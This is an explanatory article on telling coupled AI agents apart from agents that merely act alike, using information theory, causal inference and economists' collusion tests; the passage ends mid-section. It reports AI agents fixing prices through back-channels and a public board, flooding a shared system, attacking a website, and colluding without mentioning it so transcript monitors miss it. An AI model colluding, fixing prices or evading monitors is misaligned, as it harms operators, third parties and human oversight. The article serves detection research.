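# Telling coupled AI agents from agents that merely act alike: behavioural and internal evidence of coordination

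## What it means for agents to be coupled, and why it matters

An AI agent is a running instance of a model that receives inputs and produces messages or actions. Agents increasingly work alongside each other in shared codebases and markets, and they often behave alike. Researchers studying coordination try to determine whether this similarity comes from a link between the agents or only from something they have in common.

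Eight purchasing agents, each buying parts for a different firm, might all reject the same supplier in the same week. They may have conferred, or they may all have read the same trade report about the supplier's late deliveries. In the second case, each agent would have rejected the supplier even if the other seven had not existed. The rejection notices could be identical word for word in either case.

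Agents are coupled when, while they run, what one computes or does changes what another computes, either directly or through messages or a shared medium such as a price board. A common cause, here the trade report, acts on several agents at once and makes them alike without any link between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It notes that agents cannot work together unless their decisions correlate, but that the correlation may come from explicit communication or from a common cause, and does not by itself show that the agents are working together.

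### Routes to the same decision

The eight agents may all be running on the same model. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and any number of agents can run on one set of weights. Such agents may make the same choices without communicating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents in these game experiments shared a code repository, so some may have copied the name. Communication is a less likely explanation for a result from a fiction workshop, where agents in several runs, with no guidance on subject, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs could not confer unless something carried over from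 one run to the next.

Different models can also act alike because developers trained them on much the same text. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and related alignment procedures as reasons to expect uniform demand from shoppers that run on large language models (LLMs). *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which LLM players acted alike even in games that rewarded them for differing, while human players diverged. But in the shopping experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), models produced very different market shares for the same assortment of products. Unanimity among eight agents from one vendor is therefore weaker evidence of a link than unanimity among agents from several vendors, though how much weaker depends on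 how obvious the decision was.

The eight agents could also act alike because they all received the trade report, or another prompt, document or signal. An instruction to drop every supplier with more than two late deliveries would have the same effect.

Agents that learned together can keep following a convention from training without communicating. They influenced one another during training, but that influence has ended by the time they run. Hammond and colleagues showed how much a learned convention can matter. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models. The two copies learned separately, so the result bears on joint training only by analogy. The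 analogy is that agents can act together without exchanging messages when their conventions match, but may fail without them when their conventions clash.

An agent may also work out what the others will do. If the supplier needs most of its customers to survive, each agent might leave because it expects the rest to leave. This is tacit coordination, in which agents reach a joint outcome by predicting one another without exchanging messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies it through focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out so much that people converge on them without talking. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, and they describe an agent that cooperates with a near-copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice. An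 observer could mistake this for an agreement, but nothing has passed between the agents, because the first agent's forecast does not depend on what the other actually does.

The remaining route is live exchange of information, the only one that couples agents while they run. The exchange need not be a conversation. Anthropic put between three and eight seller agents into a pricing game in which all of them paid the same wholesale price. With a private back-channel, they had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. With every direct channel removed, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. If a posted price changes a rival's next price, the sellers are causally linked, whatever they intend. But sellers with the same model and the same costs might also arrive at the same price without looking at the board. One would have to alter the board to learn how much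 of the match depends on it.

An ordinary market always involves some coupling. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* finds extreme consensus among LLM shippers on the first day, before they could react to one another. After that, prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do, so each shipper's choices affect the others through the market. Whether the consensus lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. The eight purchasing agents could likewise act alike at first because of a common cause and become coupled later, once the supplier raises its prices to make up for lost orders.

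### Hidden states and mutual information

Some researchers look for coupling in what agents compute before they act. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its hidden state, or activations. For a purchasing agent that runs on a large language model, the hidden state at one layer and one word of the trade report may be a list of several thousand numbers, which an engineer with access to the model can record while the agent works. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) argue that behaviour can converge for many reasons, whereas hidden states are where agents encode one another. They conclude that a link should become visible there first, if it becomes visible anywhere before the behaviour changes.

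To compare two agents' hidden states one needs a measure of dependence. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where p(x,y) is the probability that X takes the value x and Y the value y together, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if the two were independent. With the logarithm to base 2 the answer comes in bits; with the natural logarithm it comes in nats.

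If two fair coins are tossed independently, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, the product of the individual probabilities (1/2 × 1/2). Every logarithm is then log₂ 1 = 0, so the mutual information is zero. If the coins are soldered together so that they always show the same face, only two combinations remain, each with probability 1/2, twice what independence would give. Each contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1/2, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and seeing the first coin removes all uncertainty about the second. If the coins match three times in four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

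The solder stands for coupling. If the coins are instead separate and somebody sets both by hand to match a third coin, the mutual information between them is again exactly 1 bit. The mutual information that remains once the third coin is known, called the conditional mutual information, is zero, because the first coin then adds nothing about the second. Berg and colleagues warn that a large value of their own measure can reflect direct interaction, indirect coupling, common input, shared labels or any mixture of these. Hidden states give an investigator more to look at than actions do, but the trade report affects hidden states too.

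Mutual information is also different from agreement. If all eight agents reject every supplier, they agree perfectly, but the mutual information between their decisions is zero because there was no uncertainty to remove. Two agents can share a full bit of mutual information even if one buys exactly when the other declines. Mutual information describes a whole distribution, so an investigator can't estimate it from one rejection in one week and needs many decisions, or many recordings of hidden states.

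### Coordination, coalition and collusion

Coordination, the broadest of the three terms, means that agents arrive at a joint outcome, with or without exchanging messages. A coalition is a subgroup of agents more strongly coupled to one another than to the rest. It may be harmless, as when three of the eight purchasing agents pool delivery records to check one another's arithmetic. Berg and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense, but they identify the subgroup by statistical dependence between hidden states. They reason that agents that encode one another's behaviour should show such dependence. It is less safe to infer from the dependence that agents encode one another's behaviour, since a prompt that only three of the eight received could produce the same pattern.

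Collusion is coordination by a coalition at the expense of others or of the system's operator. People disagree about what else it requires. Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* uses it the same way, but a commenter there objects that every dictionary defines collusion as a secret agreement. Neither definition fully matches how people use the word. A surprise birthday party is secret, but nobody calls it collusion. Many people did use the word for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although those agents seldom tried to hide from humans.

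*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion without requiring secrecy or intention, because the harm occurs either way. It treats the agents as players in a game in which each player sees only part of the situation, and it compares two joint policies, π and π′, each a complete set of rules for how all the players behave. If U is a player's expected payoff, π′ is weakly collusive relative to π when U(π′) > U(π) for at least two colluders and U(π′) < U(π) for at least one victim. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both policies are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

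The definition requires no link between the colluders. Suppose the supplier counts as a player and the eight buyers save money by going elsewhere. Their rejections are then weakly collusive compared with a policy of staying, even if each agent acted alone on the trade report. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives a stranger example, in which a monitoring AI reports a hacking AI to a human, who shuts it down. Under the definition, the monitor and the human have colluded against the hacker.

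Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, raise different objections. A definition in terms of payoffs needs a known payoff for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences at all. Agents can also switch between the roles of colluder and victim in the course of a game. Above all, they think, collusion requires communication, and agents that do not communicate are only coordinating. Their own definition has three parts:

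1. The members of the group have communicated with one another, possibly through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions.
2. All of them take a harmful action, where an outside party such as the platform's operator decides what counts as harmful.
3. The communication caused the action: for each acting agent there is some communication without which it would not have taken the harmful action.

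The causal clause is what distinguishes eight agents that conferred from eight that read the same report. Rose and colleagues drop it in practice because checking it requires rerunning the episode without a message to see whether the agent still does the same thing, and such counterfactual reruns are not always available. Their working definition requires only observed communication and harmful actions correlated with it. They mention an intermediate option, Granger causality, which would require that earlier communications help predict later harmful actions.

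Suppose the eight purchasing agents exchange greetings in a shared channel and then reject the supplier because of the trade report. If the operator counts the rejections as harmful, the agents meet the mathematical form of the working definition, which omits the causal clause and checks only whether they communicated and whether they all took the harmful action. The full definition is right to include that clause, but a test that removes one message at a time could miss a real influence, because an agent that heard the same warning from two colleagues would still reject the supplier if only one of the messages were removed.

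### What a mistake costs

If harmless similarity is mistaken for a coalition, the operator may shut down or separate agents that only read the same page, and the supplier may accuse eight firms of a boycott that none of them organised. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts the measures that human institutions use against collusion to AI agents. Those measures would be a poor fit for agents that have no dealings with one another.

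Measures against collusion might even make things worse when agents merely act alike, because similar behaviour can do damage without any agreement and may call for the opposite treatment. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with job requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. One remedy Anthropic proposes for such failures is a central forum where agents can agree on protocols. The obvious first step against a price cartel, by contrast, is to close the channel through which the sellers talk. An operator who mistook the flood for a conspiracy would probably cut communication when the agents needed more of it.

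Missing a real coalition, on the other hand, leaves joint action undetected. Several approaches to AI safety depend on AI systems not cooperating with one another. One is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help humans check the work of other AI systems. Hammond and colleagues warn that these approaches may be insufficient if advanced systems can learn to collude without humans knowing. Rose and colleagues suggest that collusion which agents never put into words may limit how much a monitor can catch from transcripts. In one of the environments where they tested their detectors, agents explicitly mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

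## What theory says observation can and cannot establish

When agents seldom put their coordination into words, an investigator has to rely mostly on correlations in their behaviour. Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for interpreting correlations in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose two events A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, so that p(A and B) > p(A)p(B). The rule allows three explanations: A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both (*Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). If C is the whole explanation, A and B become independent once we know whether C happened, which Reichenbach called screening off.

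His example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%, even though neither infects the other. On nights with bad food, both fall ill 64% of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8, so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those nights.

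The principle concerns the long-run pattern, so it can't establish what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was bad and about a 12% chance that they fell ill separately. Likewise, if eight purchasing agents reject a supplier in one particular week, the principle can't establish whether their decisions had a shared cause.

Some philosophers reject the common cause principle. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory whose process yields a chemical 80% of the time, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Starting the process causes both, but knowing that it started doesn't make the chemical and the pollutant independent. The objection matters less for software, because its random numbers usually come from a seed that an engineer can record, and a seed shared by two agents is another common cause.

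### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two purchasing agents each buy or reject every week, and a trade report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. In the shared-report case, each agent follows the report 90% of the time and independently does the opposite 10% of the time. They agree when both follow it or both depart from it, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the copying case, agent 1 ignores the report and tosses a coin, and agent 2 copies agent 1's decision with an 18% error rate. They again agree 82% of the time.

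In both cases, both agents buy in 41% of weeks, both reject in 41%, and each buys alone in 9%. Seeing one agent's decision reduces the uncertainty about the other's from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so the mutual information is 0.32 bits. Because these probabilities are identical in the two cases, no statistic that uses only the decisions can separate them, however long the record.

If the investigator also has the reports, conditional mutual information can separate them. For a third variable Z it is

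$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{z}p(z)\sum_{x,y}p(x,y\mid z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

Conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information within each group of weeks that share a value of Z. In the shared-report case, the agents depart from the report independently within each group, so it is zero. In the copying case, the report is unrelated to either decision, so all 0.32 bits remain. Even if agent 1 had followed the report with 10% error and agent 2 had then copied agent 1, 0.12 bits would remain.

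An investigator who can control agent 1 can tell the two cases apart without the reports. If the investigator forces agent 1 to buy every week, agent 2 still buys half the time in the shared-report case, because it follows the report. In the copying case, it buys 82% of the time.

| | Shared report | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Mutual information | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Conditional mutual information given the report | 0 | 0.32 bits |
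| How often agent 2 buys when agent 1 is forced to buy | 50% | 82% |

### When the common cause is missing from the record

Conditional mutual information can account for a common cause only if somebody has identified and recorded it. If two agents have two common causes, such as a trade report and a revised prompt, sorting the weeks by the report alone will generally leave the agents' actions correlated. The same problem arises when the record is too coarse, for example if an operator logs only whether each report was unfavourable but the agents also responded to how late the deliveries were.

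An investigator can also condition on the wrong variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a variable can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. For example, if agent 1 posts to a message board and agent 2 reads only the board, the posts are a relay that screens off the two agents from each other. The agents' conditional mutual information given the posts is then zero, even though they are coupled. An investigator should therefore condition on what reaches the agents from outside, such as the trade report, and not on anything the agents write.

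The problem is harder in social networks, because whatever makes two people alike may also be why they are connected. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observation alone generally can't separate influence from this kind of similarity. Suppose Ian and Joey became friends because they have a similar taste for thrills, which nobody recorded. If Joey jumped off a bridge last week, he probably likes thrills. Ian then probably does too, which makes him more likely to jump this week. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him.

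Accounting for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. Other researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's behaviour should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this asymmetry. Recording either the traits that drive behaviour or the traits that drive friendship would work, but they call measuring every relevant cause "Utopian". Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, later found a partial solution. The hidden traits can be estimated from the overall pattern of friendships if the network grew according to one of two particular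 models.

Similarly, when an operator puts agents in the same channel because they have the same role, they will act alike whether or not they use the channel. The operator is better placed than a sociologist, however, because the shared traits may be a prompt, a set of weights and some documents, all of which it can log. A market regulator who sees only prices and orders is much closer to the sociologist's position.

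### The limit set by inputs

Suppose an operator does log every input. Information theory then limits how much mutual information unlinked agents can have. The relevant theorem, the data-processing inequality, applies to any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y, and states that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

The proof is short. One can split the information that X carries about Y and Z together in two ways:

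$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Since Z depends on X only through Y, the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y). This means that processing Y can't add information about X, though it may lose some.

Now suppose two agents receive inputs U₁ and U₂ and compute hidden states H₁ and H₂ from these alone, plus any randomness private to each agent. Anything that connects the hidden states must pass through the inputs, so applying the inequality at each end gives

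$$I(H_1;H_2)\le I(U_1;U_2)$$

Identical weights alone create no mutual information, because they don't vary between recordings. Two copies of a model that process one fixed prompt without randomness have identical hidden states and zero mutual information. Weights affect how much information about a shared input the hidden states retain, but any dependence between the copies' hidden states has to come from the input.

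The other consequence is that when inputs are independent, the true mutual information is zero, whatever models the agents run on. Estimates from a limited number of recordings are still often somewhat above zero.

The same limit applies to decisions. In the shared-report case, the inputs share 1 bit and the decisions share 0.32 bits, which is within the limit. If no report had gone out in the copying case, the outside inputs would have been independent and the limit would have been zero. Finding 0.32 bits would then have shown either that something passed between the agents or that the log of inputs was incomplete. A value below the limit doesn't show whether there is a link. Agents that read the same long document may share thousands of bits of input, so the inequality is mainly useful in experiments with controlled inputs. It is directly relevant to the trained agents of Berg and colleagues,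 which received the same target as the rest of their group.

### What time order adds

Causes come before their effects, so dated records hold more than a tally of joint decisions. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, uses this fact. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows, as Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*, describe it. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer*, expresses the same idea as a conditional mutual information. With one step of history it is

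$$T_{X\to Y}=I(Y_{t+1};X_t\mid Y_t)$$

Transfer entropy measures how much knowing agent 1's decision today reduces the uncertainty about agent 2's decision tomorrow, for someone who already knows agent 2's decision today. For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent up to a factor of 2, according to *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009).

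Both measures have a direction, unlike mutual information, and both discount similarity that agents carry over from the past. Schreiber simulated a line of units, each driven by the neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the units settled into a repeating pattern and no longer exchanged information. Their mutual information was still one bit, but the transfer entropy was zero. At every coupling strength he tried, the transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero.

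Both measures fail when a common cause reaches the agents after different delays. Suppose a new report comes out every day, independent of the last, and agent 1 acts on it after one day and agent 2 after two, each with 10% error. Agent 1's decision on Tuesday and agent 2's on Wednesday both come from Monday's report. The transfer entropy is therefore 0.32 bits from agent 1 to agent 2 and zero in the other direction. The dated record would look the same if agent 1 had tossed a coin every day and agent 2 had copied the previous day's result with 18% error. This is the same ambiguity as before, but now the data also seem to show who led and who followed. Unequal delays are not unusual among AI agents, since one may take longer than another to read the same page.

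A common input is less likely to create a false link if it reaches both agents at the same moment. In the simulations in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (Arai, 2019), delayed inputs produced false directed links, but simultaneous ones did not. However, those inputs did not depend on earlier ones. If each report resembles the previous one, agent 1's decision yesterday provides additional, imperfect information about a situation that still affects agent 2 today. That decision can then improve a forecast of agent 2's behaviour even if the agents are not linked.

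Some refinements help with other errors but can't rule out a hidden common cause. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found this for one of them, which runs the series backwards and checks whether the apparent direction of influence reverses. Timing can at least show which links are suspect. *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays* examined recordings from a turtle in which the delay from a light source to one brain region equalled the sum of the delays from the light to the retina and from the retina to that region. Those times fit a signal that passes through the retina, which is the known route, but they would also fit a light that drives the retina and the brain region separately.

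The effective remedy is again to record the common cause so that the analysis can adjust for it. Tan and colleagues did this in a simulation with three recorded common influences, and 4.7% of the links they reported were false, compared with 12.9% for a standard Granger-type model.

### Dependence that no pair reveals

Agents can also be linked without any two of them being correlated. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a coin to decide whether to buy, and agent 3 buys the following week if exactly one of them bought (an "exclusive or" rule). Agent 3's decision depends entirely on the other two, yet all four combinations of its decision and agent 1's are equally likely. The same holds for every other pair, so the mutual information between any two agents is zero. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses this system to show that the transfer entropy from either source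 alone is also zero.

Total correlation detects the dependence because it measures all three agents together. It is the sum of the agents' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of their joint behaviour. Here the separate uncertainties add up to 3 bits, but the first two decisions determine the third, so the joint uncertainty is 2 bits and the total correlation is 1 bit. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their method works from pairs and may give similar results for groups with different joint structures.

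Measuring a whole group of agents quickly gets harder as the group grows. Two agents that each make a yes-or-no decision have four joint patterns to count, and eight agents have 256. An investigator may also want to separate redundant information, which several agents each hold, from synergistic information, which is available only from the agents taken together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that the full separation becomes intractable at six or more variables. Agents that hold the same information are therefore relatively easy to find, since the overlap can be detected by comparing any two of them, but agents with complementary roles may be much harder to find.

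The exclusive-or system also shows how conditioning can mislead. Agents 1 and 2 have no link, and their mutual information is zero. Given what agent 3 did, however, agent 1's decision determines agent 2's, and their conditional mutual information is 1 bit. As James and colleagues stress, conditioning on a variable doesn't simply subtract its influence. An investigator who studied only the weeks in which agent 3 bought would find that agents 1 and 2 had always disagreed the week before, and might well suspect them of taking turns. Positive conditional mutual information is therefore good evidence of a link only if the third variable is not a result of what the agents did.

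### Coordination without a link

Even a perfect test for coupling would not detect tacit coordination. Suppose the purchasing agents all abandon a supplier because each forecasts that the others will, and the supplier fails. Their decisions are independent given each agent's inputs, and secretly forcing one agent to stay wouldn't change what the others do. An investigator would correctly conclude that the agents are not coupled, although the supplier is harmed as much as if they were.

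This case differs from eight agents that each dislike late deliveries because the agents here act on a forecast. If told that it was the supplier's only customer, an agent that had acted on its forecast might stay, but one that had acted on the deliveries would still leave. So the relevant change is to an agent's beliefs about the others rather than to their behaviour.

Expectations can measurably affect a group's behaviour. In an experiment by Riedl and Rosas, groups of ten language-model agents guessed integers whose sum had to match a hidden target. The agents saw neither the group's size nor one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Under the basic instructions, a measure of the stability of the group's behaviour over time was indistinguishable from zero. It rose sharply when agents were prompted to think about what the others might do.

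The feedback depended on everyone's guesses, so after the first round the agents were coupled through a shared medium and their coordination was not purely tacit. The same is true of what economists often call tacit collusion, in which sellers respond to each other's posted prices.

Closing a communication channel can't stop purely tacit coordination, because the agents never used one. The operator would instead have to change the agents' inputs, their training, or what they gain by acting together.

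## Evidence from outputs: agreement, shared errors and joint patterns

An outside investigator often has only the agents' outputs, such as their answers, prices or purchases. To infer from matching outputs that the agents are linked, the investigator needs to know how often they would match anyway, and for language models that rate is high.

### How alike models are without contact

Two competent models that never interact will agree on most easy questions because both are right, so researchers look at mistakes instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On the Hugging Face data, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on an average of 42.3% of the questions both got wrong,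 compared with 12.7% if each had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. The models had answered separately, so none of this agreement came from contact.

Common ancestry explains part of the agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed about 6.6 percentage points more often on their errors, and two with the same base architecture about 7.6 points more. Accuracy also matters. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with only 2.2 for a shared company. Buying agents from different vendors therefore lowers baseline agreement less than one might hope, particularly if all the agents are accurate.

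In the HELM data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An undisclosed common origin seems a more likely explanation than communication between the models while they answered.

More recent work finds the same thing in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

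Some reported correlations are less striking than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they knew nothing about each other or the events. So part of the correlation reflects how hard the events were to predict.

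Copies of one model are closer still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.679 between agents that ran separately on the same model, from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. A standard formula turns such a correlation ρ into the number of independent agents that N correlated agents are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

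With N = 10 and ρ = 0.679, the forecasts count as about 1.4 independent ones. Eight purchasing agents running on one model would also count as about 1.4 independent agents if their decisions were as closely correlated as these forecasts. An investigator would then learn little more from their unanimity than from one agent's decision.

Firms can appear to be boycotting the same applicants when their models merely judge alike. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. That baseline is too low, since careful recruiters who never spoke would also agree about the weakest applicants. A regulator who used it would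 wrongly conclude that the firms shared a blacklist.

### Correcting for chance

An older measure, error consistency, takes account of accuracy. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Only agreement beyond that counts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two faults in the measure. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. They propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

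$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities over the options, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement c_exp is the same chance for two independent models that put as much probability on the right answer as these two do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. On questions with four options, two models that each put 80% on the right answer have an expected agreement of 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A CAPA of zero means that accuracy alone accounts for the agreement.

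Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the rise. If the trend has continued, current models share more errors than the models in either 2025 study.

When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models, every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy. An AI monitor that approves another agent's bad work may also be making the same mistake independently, without coordinating with that agent.

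CAPA and the random rate that Kim and colleagues used share a weakness as baselines for detecting links. Both assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But people who write multiple-choice questions usually try to make at least one wrong option tempting, and two models that independently choose that option will agree more often than the baseline predicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison. Each model answers every question five times, and for each question the method estimates how often wrong answers coincide among models outside the pair under study. A pair stands out only if its wrong answers coincide more often than those of other models that got the same question wrong.

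An operator who controls the agents can measure the baseline directly by running isolated copies many times on the same input. If an isolated purchasing agent rejects the supplier in nine runs out of ten, eight agents that never communicate will all reject it 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If it rejects the supplier in half its runs, all eight will reject it 0.4% of the time, and unanimity would need an explanation. The replay must include every input the agents received, or a common cause could still be mistaken for a link between them.

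### The economists' test for bid rigging

Economists studying collusion faced this problem long before language models existed. Construction firms' bids for public contracts rise and fall together because the firms face similar costs. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) worked out which patterns of bids are consistent with competition after accounting for public information about costs, such as each firm's distance from the site.

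Their model implies that competing bids are conditionally independent. If b₁ to bₙ are the bids and z is the public information, the joint distribution of the bids is the product of the separate ones:

$$G(b_1,\dots,b_n\mid z)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}G_i(b_i\mid z)$$

The bids should also be exchangeable, meaning that their distribution should depend on the firms' costs, regardless of which firm is which. If two firms swapped their distances and spare capacity, the distributions of their bids should swap as well. In practice, an investigator fits a formula that predicts each bid from the public information. If the firms are competing, the formula's errors for any two firms should be uncorrelated, and the same formula should work for every firm.

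Bajari and Ye applied the test to construction firms in the American Midwest, and the vast majority of bidders appeared to satisfy both conditions. They did not treat failure as proof of a cartel. They then asked industry experts about the firms' likely costs and used Bayes's theorem to compare a competitive model of the market with collusive ones.

Honest firms can fail the test if the record of costs is incomplete. Suppose every bidder can see that a site has poor drainage, but the investigator's file does not mention it. If this shared cost moves bids by a standard deviation of 3%, and each firm's private circumstances move its own bid by 4%, the unexplained parts of any two bids will have a correlation of 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. The bids would fail the independence condition but still pass the exchangeability condition, because the drainage affects all the firms alike. An unrecorded cost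 that only two firms share, such as the price charged by a common gravel supplier, would make the bids fail both conditions and make those two firms look like a bidding ring.

A real ring can also satisfy both conditions if its members script their losing bids to vary as independent bids would.

For AI bidders, a shared model has much the same effect as an unrecorded shared cost. If the model misinterprets an unusual clause in the tender, every bidder using it may misprice the job in the same direction. Copies of one model should pass the exchangeability condition easily because they follow the same rule. Their errors will fail the independence condition unless the investigator includes the text of the tender, or the model's typical response to it, in the public information.

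Later economists looked for tests that work even when some relevant data are missing. *Missing bids* (2019) examines procurement auctions, in which the lowest bid wins, and finds suspiciously few losing bids just above the winning one. A firm that wins this way could have bid higher and still won, so its bid is hard to explain as competitive. This inference holds even when firms share unrecorded costs, because it depends on what a firm could have gained by bidding differently, not on whether bids are correlated. The paper uses this reasoning to define "safe tests", which competitive bidders always pass and colluders may fail. Applying such a test to AI agents would require the further assumption that they bid competently. A firm that repeatedly forgoes profit probably has a reason, but a language model may do so because it is bad at bidding.

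### A guessing game without messages

So far the comparisons have mostly concerned pairs of agents and single decisions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for structure in a whole group over time. Riedl and Rosas's guessing game comes from this earlier study. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the only feedback is whether the group's total was too high or too low.

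The game is hard for agents that think alike. Suppose there are ten agents, the target is 163, and each agent repeatedly halves the range that remains. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 16, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 160. They then try 17, which gives 170, and after that they can only alternate between 16, which is too low, and 17, which is too high. To reach 163, three agents would have to say 17 and seven would have to say 16, but no agent can know which number to choose. Groups of people solve the game by settling into different roles.

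Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. All three prompts gave the rules and recommended halving the range, and the plain prompt contained nothing else. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third, which Riedl calls the theory-of-mind prompt, kept the personas and told the agents to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

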